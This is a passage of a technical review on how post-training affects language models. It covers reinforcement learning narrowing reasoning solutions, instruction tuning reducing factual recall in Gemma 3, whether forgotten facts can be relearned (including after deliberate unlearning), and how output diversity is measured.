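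Zhou and Li connect these remedies with two earlier methods. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Yuetai Li and colleagues draw answers from several checkpoints of a training run to recover solutions lost to temporal forgetting, where a model solves a problem partway through training but no longer solves it at the end. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang and colleagues average the weights of models from different stages. Zhou and Li believe that both methods work by bringing back first steps the model had abandoned. Their own tests of that explanation use Countdown. Both methods need the earlier checkpoint.

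Supervised fine-tuning can also produce broad solution coverage, but it does so by giving the model the solutions during training. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on puzzles with up to four listed solutions each. The model then covered 70.9 percent of the solutions to the test puzzles at a pass@1 of 33.3 percent, while the GRPO model covered 26.8 percent at a pass@1 of 42.9 percent. They fine-tuned the model that the GRPO run had started from, not the narrowed one, so this shows how to avoid the narrowing rather than reverse it. When they continued training the fine-tuned model with GRPO for 500 steps, its answers became highly predictable again.

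### Problems that resist even a correct start

The evidence from competition problems is less hopeful. Chen Yang calls problems that only the starting model solved "locked", and DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 such problems on his competition set. The lost puzzles can be explained by models running out of space before answering, but that explanation doesn't apply here, because more than 99 percent of the DeepScaleR responses he audited on its locked problems ended normally with a final answer. The models usually gave the same wrong answer.

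One locked problem asks for the volume left in a unit cube after removing every point within 3/5 of a corner, with distance measured as the sum of the differences along the three axes. Each corner loses a piece of volume 9/250, and subtracting eight of them leaves 89/125. But the pieces at neighboring corners overlap slightly, because 3/5 + 3/5 is more than 1. Adding back the overlaps, which total 1/250, gives the correct answer, 179/250. The trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. An answer that Yang prints identifies the overlap, the step needed for the correct answer, but then expresses doubt and returns to 89/125.

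The answer key is right here, but a wrong key would also make a confident model look locked. Yang's audit searched for correct answers that the checker had missed and was not designed to find errors in the key.

Yang tested how firmly problems were locked using the 22 that were locked for ProRL in his earlier set of 1,000, under a 16,000-token limit. The starting model had solved each of them between 1 and 18 times in 256 attempts. On average, ProRL gave the same wrong answer to a given problem in 88 percent of its attempts. Yang drew 4,096 more answers per problem, half of them with top-p sampling switched off. Thirteen of the 22 still had no correct answer after 4,352 attempts in total, and two more had at most one. Sampling alone recovered the other seven, about a third.

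He then tried to rescue nine of the most persistent problems by giving ProRL the beginning of a correct solution that the starting model had written. ProRL continued from each beginning 32 times.

| Tokens of the correct solution supplied | Successful continuations |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0 of 288 |
| 32 | 0 of 288 |
| 128 | 0 of 288 |
| 512 | 2 of 288 |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 |

Most of the 44 successes came from one problem, on which all 32 continuations from 4,096 tokens succeeded. The others had 12 successes in 224 attempts, and five of the nine problems had no success at any length.

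This result conflicts with the idea that reinforcement learning only changes how a model starts. If that were so, 128 correct opening tokens should have helped. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the conflict. In Countdown, only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain after the opening, while in a competition problem there may be thousands, with many more chances to return to the familiar wrong answer. Zhou and Li found that the later model's advantage in finishing from a supplied start shrank as more calculation remained.

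Yang describes 4,096 tokens as nearly the entire solution, but the median solution among the nine was 5,813 tokens long. The supplied text therefore covered only about 70 percent of the median solution, and the decisive step may sometimes come later. It would also help to know how often the starting model finishes correctly from the same partial solutions, because if it often fails too, ProRL's failures are weaker evidence of what training did to it.

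In this part of the evidence, the 13 problems that never came back are still the best candidates for a removed capability. Yang sampled all of them at a temperature of 0.6. Because a higher temperature recovered so much in Countdown, it is the obvious thing to try next. Another is to fine-tune a narrowed model on some of its lost problems and test it on the rest, which neither Yang nor Zhou and Li did.

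### Letting the base model write most of the answer

A developer who cares more about results than about where an ability is stored can run the base model and the trained model together. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. At every step, both models pick their most likely next token. If the choices agree, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, which happens at about 4 percent of positions, the answer uses the trained model's choice.

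They tested this method on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement-trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Both models combined | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The combination kept nearly all of the trained model's gain at one attempt and solved more problems than either model at 256. Its lead at 256 attempts was 6.1 percentage points over the trained model (95 percent interval 0.8 to 11.0) and 5.9 points over the base model, though the interval for the base model comparison just includes zero. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed the same pattern, with 72.5 percent for the combination, 66.8 for the trained model and 68.3 for the base.

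Mixing answers from the two models worked less well. Zhang and colleagues took 92 percent of the attempts from the trained model and 8 percent from the base model, which matched the combination's pass@1, but this mixture reached only 61.5 percent at 256 attempts. Changing the trained model's temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 didn't help either, although they did not test a temperature as high as the one that worked best in Countdown.

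This method relies more on the earlier model than any of the Countdown remedies do, since the base model writes about 96 percent of each answer. It also runs both models at every token, so 256 attempts take far more computation than 256 attempts from either model alone. Because the pass@256 scores are totals, they don't show whether the additional problems solved include any that the model lost the ability to solve during reinforcement learning.

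## Do instruction-tuned models recall fewer facts than their base models?

Fact recall is a more direct test of capability losses from post-training than mathematics. A model can often solve a mathematics problem in several ways, but it can't work out a stadium's seating capacity if it doesn't recall it. In the best direct comparison, two instruction-tuned models in Google's Gemma 3 family recalled far fewer facts than their base models, while two comparable models lost little or nothing. Broader multiple-choice tests also show losses, but the gains are usually as large or larger.

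### One prompt for both versions

The comparison began as an entry in a competition at AKBC (2026), a workshop on building databases of facts automatically. Entrants received a subject and a relation, such as a country and its land borders, and had to list every correct answer. The other relations were the area of a place, the capacity of a venue, the winners of an award, the stock exchanges that list a company and the city where a person died. An area or capacity counted as correct if it was within 5 percent of the reference value. Entrants could use open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total, but could not fine-tune them or look anything up.

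Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe the third-place entry. To choose a model, they first ran a quick test on 100 places whose areas they knew. They asked each model for each area in several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers per wording, and computed two scores. Accuracy is the share of places for which the model's most frequent answer was right. The sampling ceiling is the share for which at least one answer was right, so no method of choosing among the samples can score higher.

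The base models had to complete an unfinished sentence, such as "The area of X is". The instruction-tuned models received the question in their chat interface and, separately, the same kind of unfinished sentence. Without that second condition, the difference in prompts could explain any gap between the two versions. There were 100 places, so each figure in the table is both a percentage and a count.

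| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 72 | 37 | 32 | 84 | 47 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88 | 59 | 58 | 95 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 64 | 64 | 82 | 77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71 | 63 | 66 | 90 | 87 |

With the matched prompt, the base version of Gemma-3-27B gave 88 correct answers out of 100 and the tuned version gave 58. The tuned version gave 59 through its chat interface, so the choice of prompt made almost no difference. The drop of 30 is far too large to be chance, but the drops of 8 for Gemma-2-27B and 5 for Mistral-Nemo could be. Still, the base model did at least as well as the tuned one in all eight comparisons that Khalil and Mourad ran on areas and capacities.

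They also reported only each model's score with its best wording, which they picked using the same 100 places. This favors models whose scores vary a lot with wording, as base models' scores often do. It could explain some of the smaller gaps, but hardly a gap of 30.

The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model recalled many more areas than the Gemma 2 base model of the same size, but after instruction tuning the Gemma 2 model recalled more. Instruction tuning in general therefore can't explain the loss, and Khalil and Mourad conclude that it depends on the particular tuning run. They could not trace the loss to a stage of post-training because they compared only the base models with the finished versions.

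### What a lower ceiling can show

Khalil and Mourad distinguish two kinds of loss. In Gemma 2 and Mistral-Nemo, the ceiling barely changes, so the tuned model still produces most of the right answers but settles on them less often. In the Gemma 3 models, the ceiling drops by 26 and 37 points, so they conclude that the tuned model "forgot" facts.

The samples are too few to support that word. If a model gives the right answer 2 percent of the time, ten samples will miss it about four times in five, and even 40 samples, pooled over four wordings, will miss it 45 percent of the time. Zero right answers in ten samples only rules out a probability above about 26 percent. The missing areas could therefore be suppressed rather than removed. Later in the paper, Khalil and Mourad write more cautiously that such facts become "extremely rare" in the tuned model's output, which fits the data better.

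Varied guesses can also raise the ceiling without any extra knowledge. Suppose a model knows an area only to within a factor of two and spreads its guesses evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. Each guess has about a 14 percent chance of landing within 5 percent of the true value, so ten guesses have a 79 percent chance of at least one hit. A tuned model that repeats one wrong number ten times would have a much lower ceiling, though it might know just as much. Part of the fall in the ceiling may therefore reflect a loss of variety. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain this way, because scattered guesses seldom make the right answer the most common one.

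The paper is also inconsistent about which prompt produced the tuned models' ceilings. Its text presents them as results of the matched completion prompt, but its table labels them as chat results. This probably matters little for Gemma-3-27B, because its two accuracy scores are close.

Other prompts might also bring out more facts. In the same competition, *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) prompted an instruction-tuned 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to identify the place, recall its area, convert the units and only then answer. The model scored 0.82 on area questions with these steps and 0.55 without them, a difference nearly as large as the drop in Gemma-3-27B. The paper did not test a base model, and some of the improvement may come from fewer unit and formatting errors. Still, a tuned model's score on a direct question can greatly understate what it can recall.

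*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives a possible reason. It reports that models store individual facts in ways that depend partly on the task, so a fact that a model can't recall in one format may be available in another. A relearning experiment could show whether the missing areas are still stored, but the competition banned fine-tuning, so the entry did not include that test.

### The full competition score

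On the whole task, Khalil and Mourad scored 0.684 with the Gemma-3-27B base model and 0.568 with its tuned version, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.116 difference overstates the effect of tuning because the two versions ran in different systems. The base model completed a list of example sentences 64 to 256 times, and the system kept the answers that recurred. The tuned model answered in chat, with varied hints on how to approach each question and a separate yes-or-no check of every candidate answer.

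They then ran the completion system on both versions of all four models, so that only the weights differed:

| Model | Score lost with the tuned weights |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.085 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.085 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.016 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.000 |

For Gemma-3-27B, about three quarters of the original gap remains. Over the 475 test questions, a loss of 0.085 equals about 40 fully correct answers. This loss also implies that the tuned model scored about 0.60 in the completion system, which is higher than it scored in the chat system built for it.

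Khalil and Mourad designed the completion system around a base model, but this does not put every tuned model at a disadvantage, since Gemma-2-27B lost nothing in the same system.

A stronger objection is that the official score measures more than recall. Nearly a fifth of the questions have no correct answer, for example because the person is still alive. A system earns full marks on these questions for leaving the answer blank and nothing for guessing. A tuned model that guesses too readily would therefore lose points without having forgotten anything, and the overall scores do not separate guessing from forgetting. The area test avoids this problem because every place has an area.

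The losses also differ between relations. In the comparison of the two different systems, the base model led by 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on capacities, but by only 0.012 on land borders. Both models scored around 0.95 on borders, which left little room for a difference.

### Losses counted question by question

Four model pairs and six relations are a narrow basis for a claim about factual knowledge. Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted both the questions that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right.

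Their correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy a gets this share of questions right by luck:

(1 − a) / (k − 1).

A question is lost by chance alone if the model guessed it correctly before training and gets it wrong afterwards. Assuming the guesses before and after are independent, the expected share of such questions is

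(1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 percent. Before training, 6.7 percent of the answers were lucky guesses, and after training 30 percent are wrong, so chance accounts for about 2 points of loss. If 10 percent of the questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the corrected loss is 8 points. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6 for this example, which does not follow from their formula.) If instead 15 percent went from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, accuracy still falls by 10 points, but the corrected loss is 13 points and the corrected gain is 3, because the formula for gains also subtracts 2 points.

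The table shows their corrected losses and gains from instruction tuning, in percentage points, with the loss first in each cell.

| Model | All questions | Culture | Knowledge | Liberal arts | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.5 / 10.5 | 11.7 / 7.9 | 6.8 / 13.3 | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.5 / 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 / 11.0 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.4 / 11.9 |
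| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0 / 8.9 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 4.5 / 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.7 / 8.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 4.4 / 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 / 11.4 | 25.3 / 3.9 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 7.6 / 9.8 | 5.9 / 15.1 |

Gains exceeded losses overall in every model. The largest gains were in mathematics, where models gained 16 to 19 points and lost 4 to 8. The clearest net losses were in what Harmon and colleagues call culture and knowledge. By their estimate, the Llama base model truly knew the answers to 79 percent of the culture questions, and it lost about a third of those after instruction tuning. Larger Qwen models lost slightly less overall, but their losses in culture and knowledge did not shrink with size.

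Reasoning training produced similar losses. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the Qwen2.5-32B base model, lost 15.7 points on culture and 13.2 on knowledge but gained 22.5 in mathematics.

The correction removes only blind guessing. The models wrote out their reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, so a question can still count as lost or gained just because a model's answer varies from run to run.

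Results for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, give a rough idea of the size of the noise. Harmon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning left it largely unchanged from its starting model, yet they measured a loss of 1.3 points and a gain of 1.4. Noise of that size cannot explain a 15-point loss on culture, though the noise may be larger for weaker models, which are more often unsure.

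### What the culture and knowledge questions test

Despite their names, the Culture and Knowledge categories consist mostly of tasks that test something other than factual recall. Culture contains two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. One asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and the other asks which film most resembles a given list. Knowledge combines an object-counting task, a reading test based on children's stories, and two small sets of questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Counting objects and understanding a story require little factual recall. Harmon and colleagues also grouped together tasks with similar patterns of loss and gain, so some of the concentration comes from how they drew the categories.

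The prompts also differed, since only the base models saw worked examples. For an unusual task like matching films, such examples show both what kind of answer to give and how to format it, which probably gave the base models an advantage. The concentration of losses in culture is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning erases cultural knowledge.

The liberal arts and science categories test knowledge more directly. Liberal arts contains 19 MMLU subjects, including history, law and geography, and its losses and gains are roughly equal. In science and technology, which is also mostly MMLU subjects, gains are about twice the losses. The tuned models had an advantage on these exams because they reasoned before answering, while the base models answered directly.

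Some apparent forgetting is a failure to follow the test's format. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4 points overall, the largest loss among the models trained from a base model, but Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that it often ignored the prompt and sometimes printed random text in several languages. Some models trained to reason about code gave a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a program. The correction for guessing counts all these failures as lost knowledge.

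Multiple-choice tests also measure recognition, which is easier than recall. A model may pick the right area from four options but fail to produce it without them. So the near balance on exam subjects doesn't contradict the large drop in the Gemma 3 models' recall, especially since Harmon and colleagues didn't test any Gemma models.

### Are rare facts hit hardest?

Long-tail facts, which appear only rarely in the pretraining data, seem the most likely to disappear. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) treat this loss as an established part of the alignment tax. They argue that preference-training examples mostly concern common topics, and that models learn to hedge or decline to answer obscure questions because wrong answers are penalized. Hedging or declining would lower measured recall without removing the fact from the model.

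The survey supports these claims mainly with general work on preference training and instruction tuning. Two of its sources, the InstructGPT study by Ouyang and colleagues and *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measure average scores on general benchmarks. Neither compares recall before and after post-training for facts grouped by how often they appear in the pretraining data. The survey also cites direct evidence that models answer questions about rare facts less well, but this evidence concerns what models learn in pretraining and doesn't show that post-training widens the gap.

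Khalil and Mourad's results hint that the base model's advantage may be larger for facts that appear in fewer documents. Its lead was much larger on stadium capacities, which may appear in only a few documents for a small stadium, than on countries' borders, which many documents describe. But borders are names and capacities are numbers, the border scores had almost no room to improve, and that comparison also changed the prompting system.

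A direct test would count how often each fact appears in a model's pretraining data, then give the base and tuned versions the same prompt and draw several hundred answers per fact. The Olmo 3 models would suit this test because their developers publish the pretraining data as well as the checkpoints. If recall fell by the same proportion for common and rare facts, the claim that alignment reduces recall of rare facts the most would be wrong.

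## Are the missing facts erased or hard to reach?

In most experiments on this question, the facts that fine-tuned models had stopped producing were still in the weights. The models produced them again after a better prompt or after further training on other facts. But fine-tuning can also damage facts that a model knew well, especially when it teaches the model new facts about similar subjects. Neither finding shows what happened to the place areas that Gemma 3 stopped recalling after instruction tuning. The most informative test is to retrain a model on some of its lost facts and check whether the others return. A brief search found no study that had done this for losses from ordinary post-training.

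### Right answers in a form the test rejects

Sometimes a model still gives the right answer, but in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on multiple-choice medical exam questions with explained answers. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, fell from 65.0 to 44.0 percent when only exact matches with an accepted answer counted. Its score on the non-medical subjects of MMLU, where the model only has to choose among options, rose slightly, from 64.8 to 65.5 percent.

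A second experiment gives better evidence because it tests recall, which is harder than recognizing an answer. The researchers took 300 trivia questions on which the base model's answer was marked correct and the tuned model's was marked wrong. In 77.3 percent of these cases, the tuned model's answer was too wordy or in the wrong format. The rest were wrong answers, refusals, and valid answers that the exact-match rule rejected.

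When the researchers put four worked examples before each question, the tuned model correctly answered 90 percent of the 300 questions it had failed. The examples showed the answer format but did not contain the facts needed to answer. Even if they fixed every formatting error, they must also have fixed at least 38 of the 68 other failures. Erasure can therefore explain at most 30 of the 300 failures.

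The style of the training answers seems to matter a great deal. The medical answers included explanations, and the tuned model became too wordy. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, saw the opposite when they fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on new facts, using answers of about 30 tokens. The median response to a set of general instructions shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores on four benchmarks that require written answers fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU scores, which they computed from the probabilities of the options, fell by only 0.4. On a collection of reasoning problems, the share of answers the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6 to 45 percent.

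Formatting is a less likely explanation for the Gemma 3 losses because Khalil and Mourad measured them with matched prompts in several wordings. The 90 percent recovery rate may not apply to a developer's full post-training, which is much broader than fine-tuning on medical exams.

### Prompts that bring an ability back

The idea that fine-tuning hides abilities predates these experiments. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that a model first infers which task it faces and then applies the matching ability, and that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the tasks in the fine-tuning data. They found that translating a prompt into another language, which makes it less like that data, could restore abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed.

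Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, looked for more powerful prompts. They trained models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 15 classification tasks, one after another, and the models got worse at the earlier tasks. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, one model answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task, sorting questions by topic.

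The researchers first gave the models the beginning of a correct explanation. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 needed the first 40 percent of the explanation to regain its earlier accuracy, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 needed 80 percent. GPT-4o checked a sample of the 40 percent openings and judged that 27 percent of them already revealed the answer.

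They then replaced the explanation with a string of meaningless text added to the question. A search program changed the string token by token to make a chosen target text more likely. The researchers ran this search separately for each of 100 forgotten questions per task, and the models then answered more than 90 percent of them correctly.

How much this proves depends on the target text. In one version, the target was the correct answer. Success shows only that some string can make the model write that answer, which may be true of wrong answers too. In the other versions, the target was the first fifth of an explanation, either a reference explanation or one the model wrote before it forgot the task. GPT-4o judged that about 95 percent of the reference openings did not give away the answer. But another model wrote the reference explanations after seeing the right answer, so their openings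 may still point toward it.

A useful control would be to search for strings that lead to explanations of wrong answers. If the models followed these just as often, the 90 percent would measure how strong the search was rather than whether the ability survived. Guessing also matters because these tasks have few possible answers. A model that was only reminded to answer yes or no would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. The experiment tested classification skills, so it is only indirect evidence about individual facts.

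### Training on some facts and testing on others

The held-out relearning test avoids this problem if the test facts cannot be inferred from the training facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran it on a model they had pretrained on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university. They taught the model to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

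The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, fine-tuned each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent. The copy from the end of training scored 96 percent, compared with about 20 percent without this fine-tuning. Nearly all the facts that seemed lost were therefore still in the weights.

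*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar collapse, in which fine-tuning on new people erases much of a model's earlier knowledge within a few hundred steps, before the model has learned much about those people. The relearning result suggests that "erases" may be too strong a word for such an early drop.

Old facts sometimes return on their own. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered while the model trained only on new ones, before slowly declining again. Since the training data did not contain the old facts, the weights must have kept them through the collapse. But in a pretrained language model, recall recovered only if the answers to the new facts could not be guessed from their subjects. Removing a single direction from each weight update also brought back old facts, without reducing recall of the new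 ones.

Long fine-tuning can erase an ability that was at first only hard to reach. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning networks on data that lacked some rules of an artificial grammar, then training them on the full grammar again. After short fine-tuning, the networks relearned most of the omitted rules much faster than an untrained network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning. This matters for post-training, which can run through several stages. However, a model that relearns a rule slowly may still retain part of it.

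### How much survives deliberate unlearning

The held-out test has also shown how hard it is to remove facts on purpose. Developers use unlearning methods to make a model forget particular knowledge, such as how to build weapons. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Consider whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the answer only if the final weights would not be predictably different had the other year been correct. They write this as

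I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other.

Nobody can directly measure whether the missing facts are erased or hard to reach, so researchers estimated it with the relearning test. They applied three unlearning methods, mostly to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on 157 others. The facts included exam knowledge, hazardous knowledge and the years of twentieth-century events.

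For facts from pretraining, the retrained models recovered at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy. This held for all three methods, provided that the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove, so tests that use them can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

The 88 percent slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the tests were multiple choice. If the original model scored 80 percent on four-option questions, the retrained model would score 70.4 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so the retrained model would have kept about 83 percent of the original's advantage over guessing. The researchers also reported results for the learning rate that worked best on the test facts, which may raise the figure a little further.

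Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some unlearning tests add substantial new information to the model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui et al. (2025) compared unlearned vision models with a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data. Accuracy on that data rose again in the unlearned models but stayed at 50 percent in the model trained from scratch.

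Even if training designed to remove facts leaves most of them behind, ordinary post-training won't necessarily remove fewer. Deeb and Roger's main results cover only unlearning that was gentle enough to preserve the model's other knowledge, while post-training may last much longer. Post-training also teaches models new facts, which can damage old ones.

### What new facts do to old ones

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning damages facts comes from an experiment that Zorik Gekhman and colleagues designed in 2024. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated it with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They called a fact known if the model answered correctly with each of several randomly chosen sets of worked examples, and unknown if it never answered correctly. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown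 facts, then tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and answered 93 percent of the held-out facts correctly. As it went on to learn the unknown facts, its accuracy on the held-out facts dropped by about 15 points. No such drop occurred when the model was trained only on known facts. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly at the end of training.

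| Part of the model trained | Training facts | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | known and unknown | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | known and unknown | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | known and unknown | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Whole model | known only | not applicable | 95.8 |

Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while earlier research links feed-forward layers to stored facts. When trained only in its attention layers, the model learned the format but not the new facts, and it kept nearly all of the old ones.

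A second remedy works even when the developer wants the model to learn new facts. The researchers saved a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts. During further training, they penalized the model whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost as well as it had without the penalty, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak.

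To find out why learning new facts damages old ones, the researchers varied the names in the new facts. After the model learned that Bergadena, an invented place with a city-like name, was in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used random identifiers instead of names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting.

This result suggests that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. It is hard to explain by limited capacity, or by a general habit of guessing learned from training on unknown facts, because either should have caused errors whatever the names looked like. Limited capacity may still matter elsewhere. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, but that limited capacity sets a minimum on how much remains.

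Interference could overwrite an old fact or only make it harder to reach, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which happened. A relearning test on the held-out facts could help tell these apart. Both remedies prevent the damage during training, so they don't show whether a model can recover facts it has already forgotten.

In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts ended at 79.5 percent, down 2.5 points from before training and 7.4 points from the peak of 86.9 percent across all their runs. Both drops are far smaller than the 30-point drop in Gemma-3-27B, though the models, data and facts all differ.

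The type of post-training may matter too. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning reduced performance on other tasks more than reinforcement learning did, but they measured whole tasks rather than individual facts.

### Recovering facts from released models

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a relearning test on released post-trained models. It used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train instruction-tuned Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without written reasoning, rewarding only correct answers. It also removed test questions about facts in the training data.

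On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent for Llama, from 22.8 to 36.9 for OLMo and from 21.4 to 34.1 for Qwen. Training could not have taught the models the held-out facts, so many of the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge they already had. Some of the gain may come from the models learning to answer questions they would previously have declined.

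Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. For the questions that a model's single most likely answer had got wrong, they then compared how often the correct answer had appeared in the samples with how often the trained model got the question right:

| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Questions the trained model answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 6–13% |
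| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Most of the gain therefore came from making rare correct answers common. After training, models did about as well with one or two attempts as they had before with 16 or 32, and their lead over the original models narrowed substantially by 256 attempts.

The questions in the first row are especially relevant because repeated sampling had never produced the correct answer. But 128 failures only rule out success rates above about 2.3 percent, so more samples might have produced some of these answers, while others may have been harder to reach. *Inside-Out*, a 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues, also found that models can hold factual knowledge that they don't express in ordinary answers.

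This experiment doesn't measure what instruction tuning took away, because the researchers started with instruction-tuned models and did not check which facts the corresponding base models could recall. The base models might have improved just as much with the same training. Reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, whose questions the models rarely answered correctly.

The training method could affect the results of future relearning tests. On Natural Questions, SFT left Llama's accuracy slightly lower, at 29.5 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it by 16 points. If some of the facts used for retraining are gone, SFT would have to teach them as new facts, which could interfere with the held-out facts. A test that used only SFT might therefore make facts that are only hard to reach look erased.

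The claim that no light fine-tuning restores the facts lost in post-training is largely untested. Testing it on Gemma 3 would require several hundred places whose areas the base model recalls and the tuned model does not, more than Khalil and Mourad's set of 100 contains. Researchers could retrain the tuned model on half of these places and test it on the rest. As a control, they would also test places whose areas neither model knew, since training on areas could make the model better at guessing. Evidence of removal would be strongest if accuracy on the lost areas improved no more than accuracy on the control places after both SFT and reinforcement learning.

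## How much output diversity does post-training remove, and at which stage?

The most detailed study of this question compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 and found that post-training removed about two thirds of the variety in meaning among a model's answers to the same prompt. SFT caused almost all of the loss in one line of models, while DPO removed a large share of the variety in another. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model removed very little. Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, but on five of six tasks with checkable answers, most of the loss remained when the study counted only correct answers.

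### How to measure variety

When answers fall into clear categories, such as the final number in a mathematics problem, researchers often use answer-level entropy, the measure that Wu and colleagues applied to reinforcement-trained models. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use a measure that is easier to interpret, the collision probability. This is the chance that two answers drawn independently for the same prompt coincide:

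C = Σ p².

Its inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would give the same chance of a match. If a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, C is 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9. If the split is 92 and 8 percent, the effective number is about 1.2.

Free text needs a different approach, because two summaries or stories almost never match word for word. Researchers use a small network to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The embedding distance of a set of answers is

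D = 1 − the average cosine over all pairs of answers.

A set of identical answers therefore scores 0.

The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of distinct answers. For K answers, it takes the K × K table of cosines, divides it by K, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result. These add up to 1, as probabilities do, and the score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The Vendi score ranges from 1 for identical answers, which produce one eigenvalue of 1, to K for unrelated answers, which produce K eigenvalues of 1/K. Two answers with a cosine of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of about 1.2, so they count as little more than one answer. Because the Vendi score and the embedding distance use the same cosines, agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

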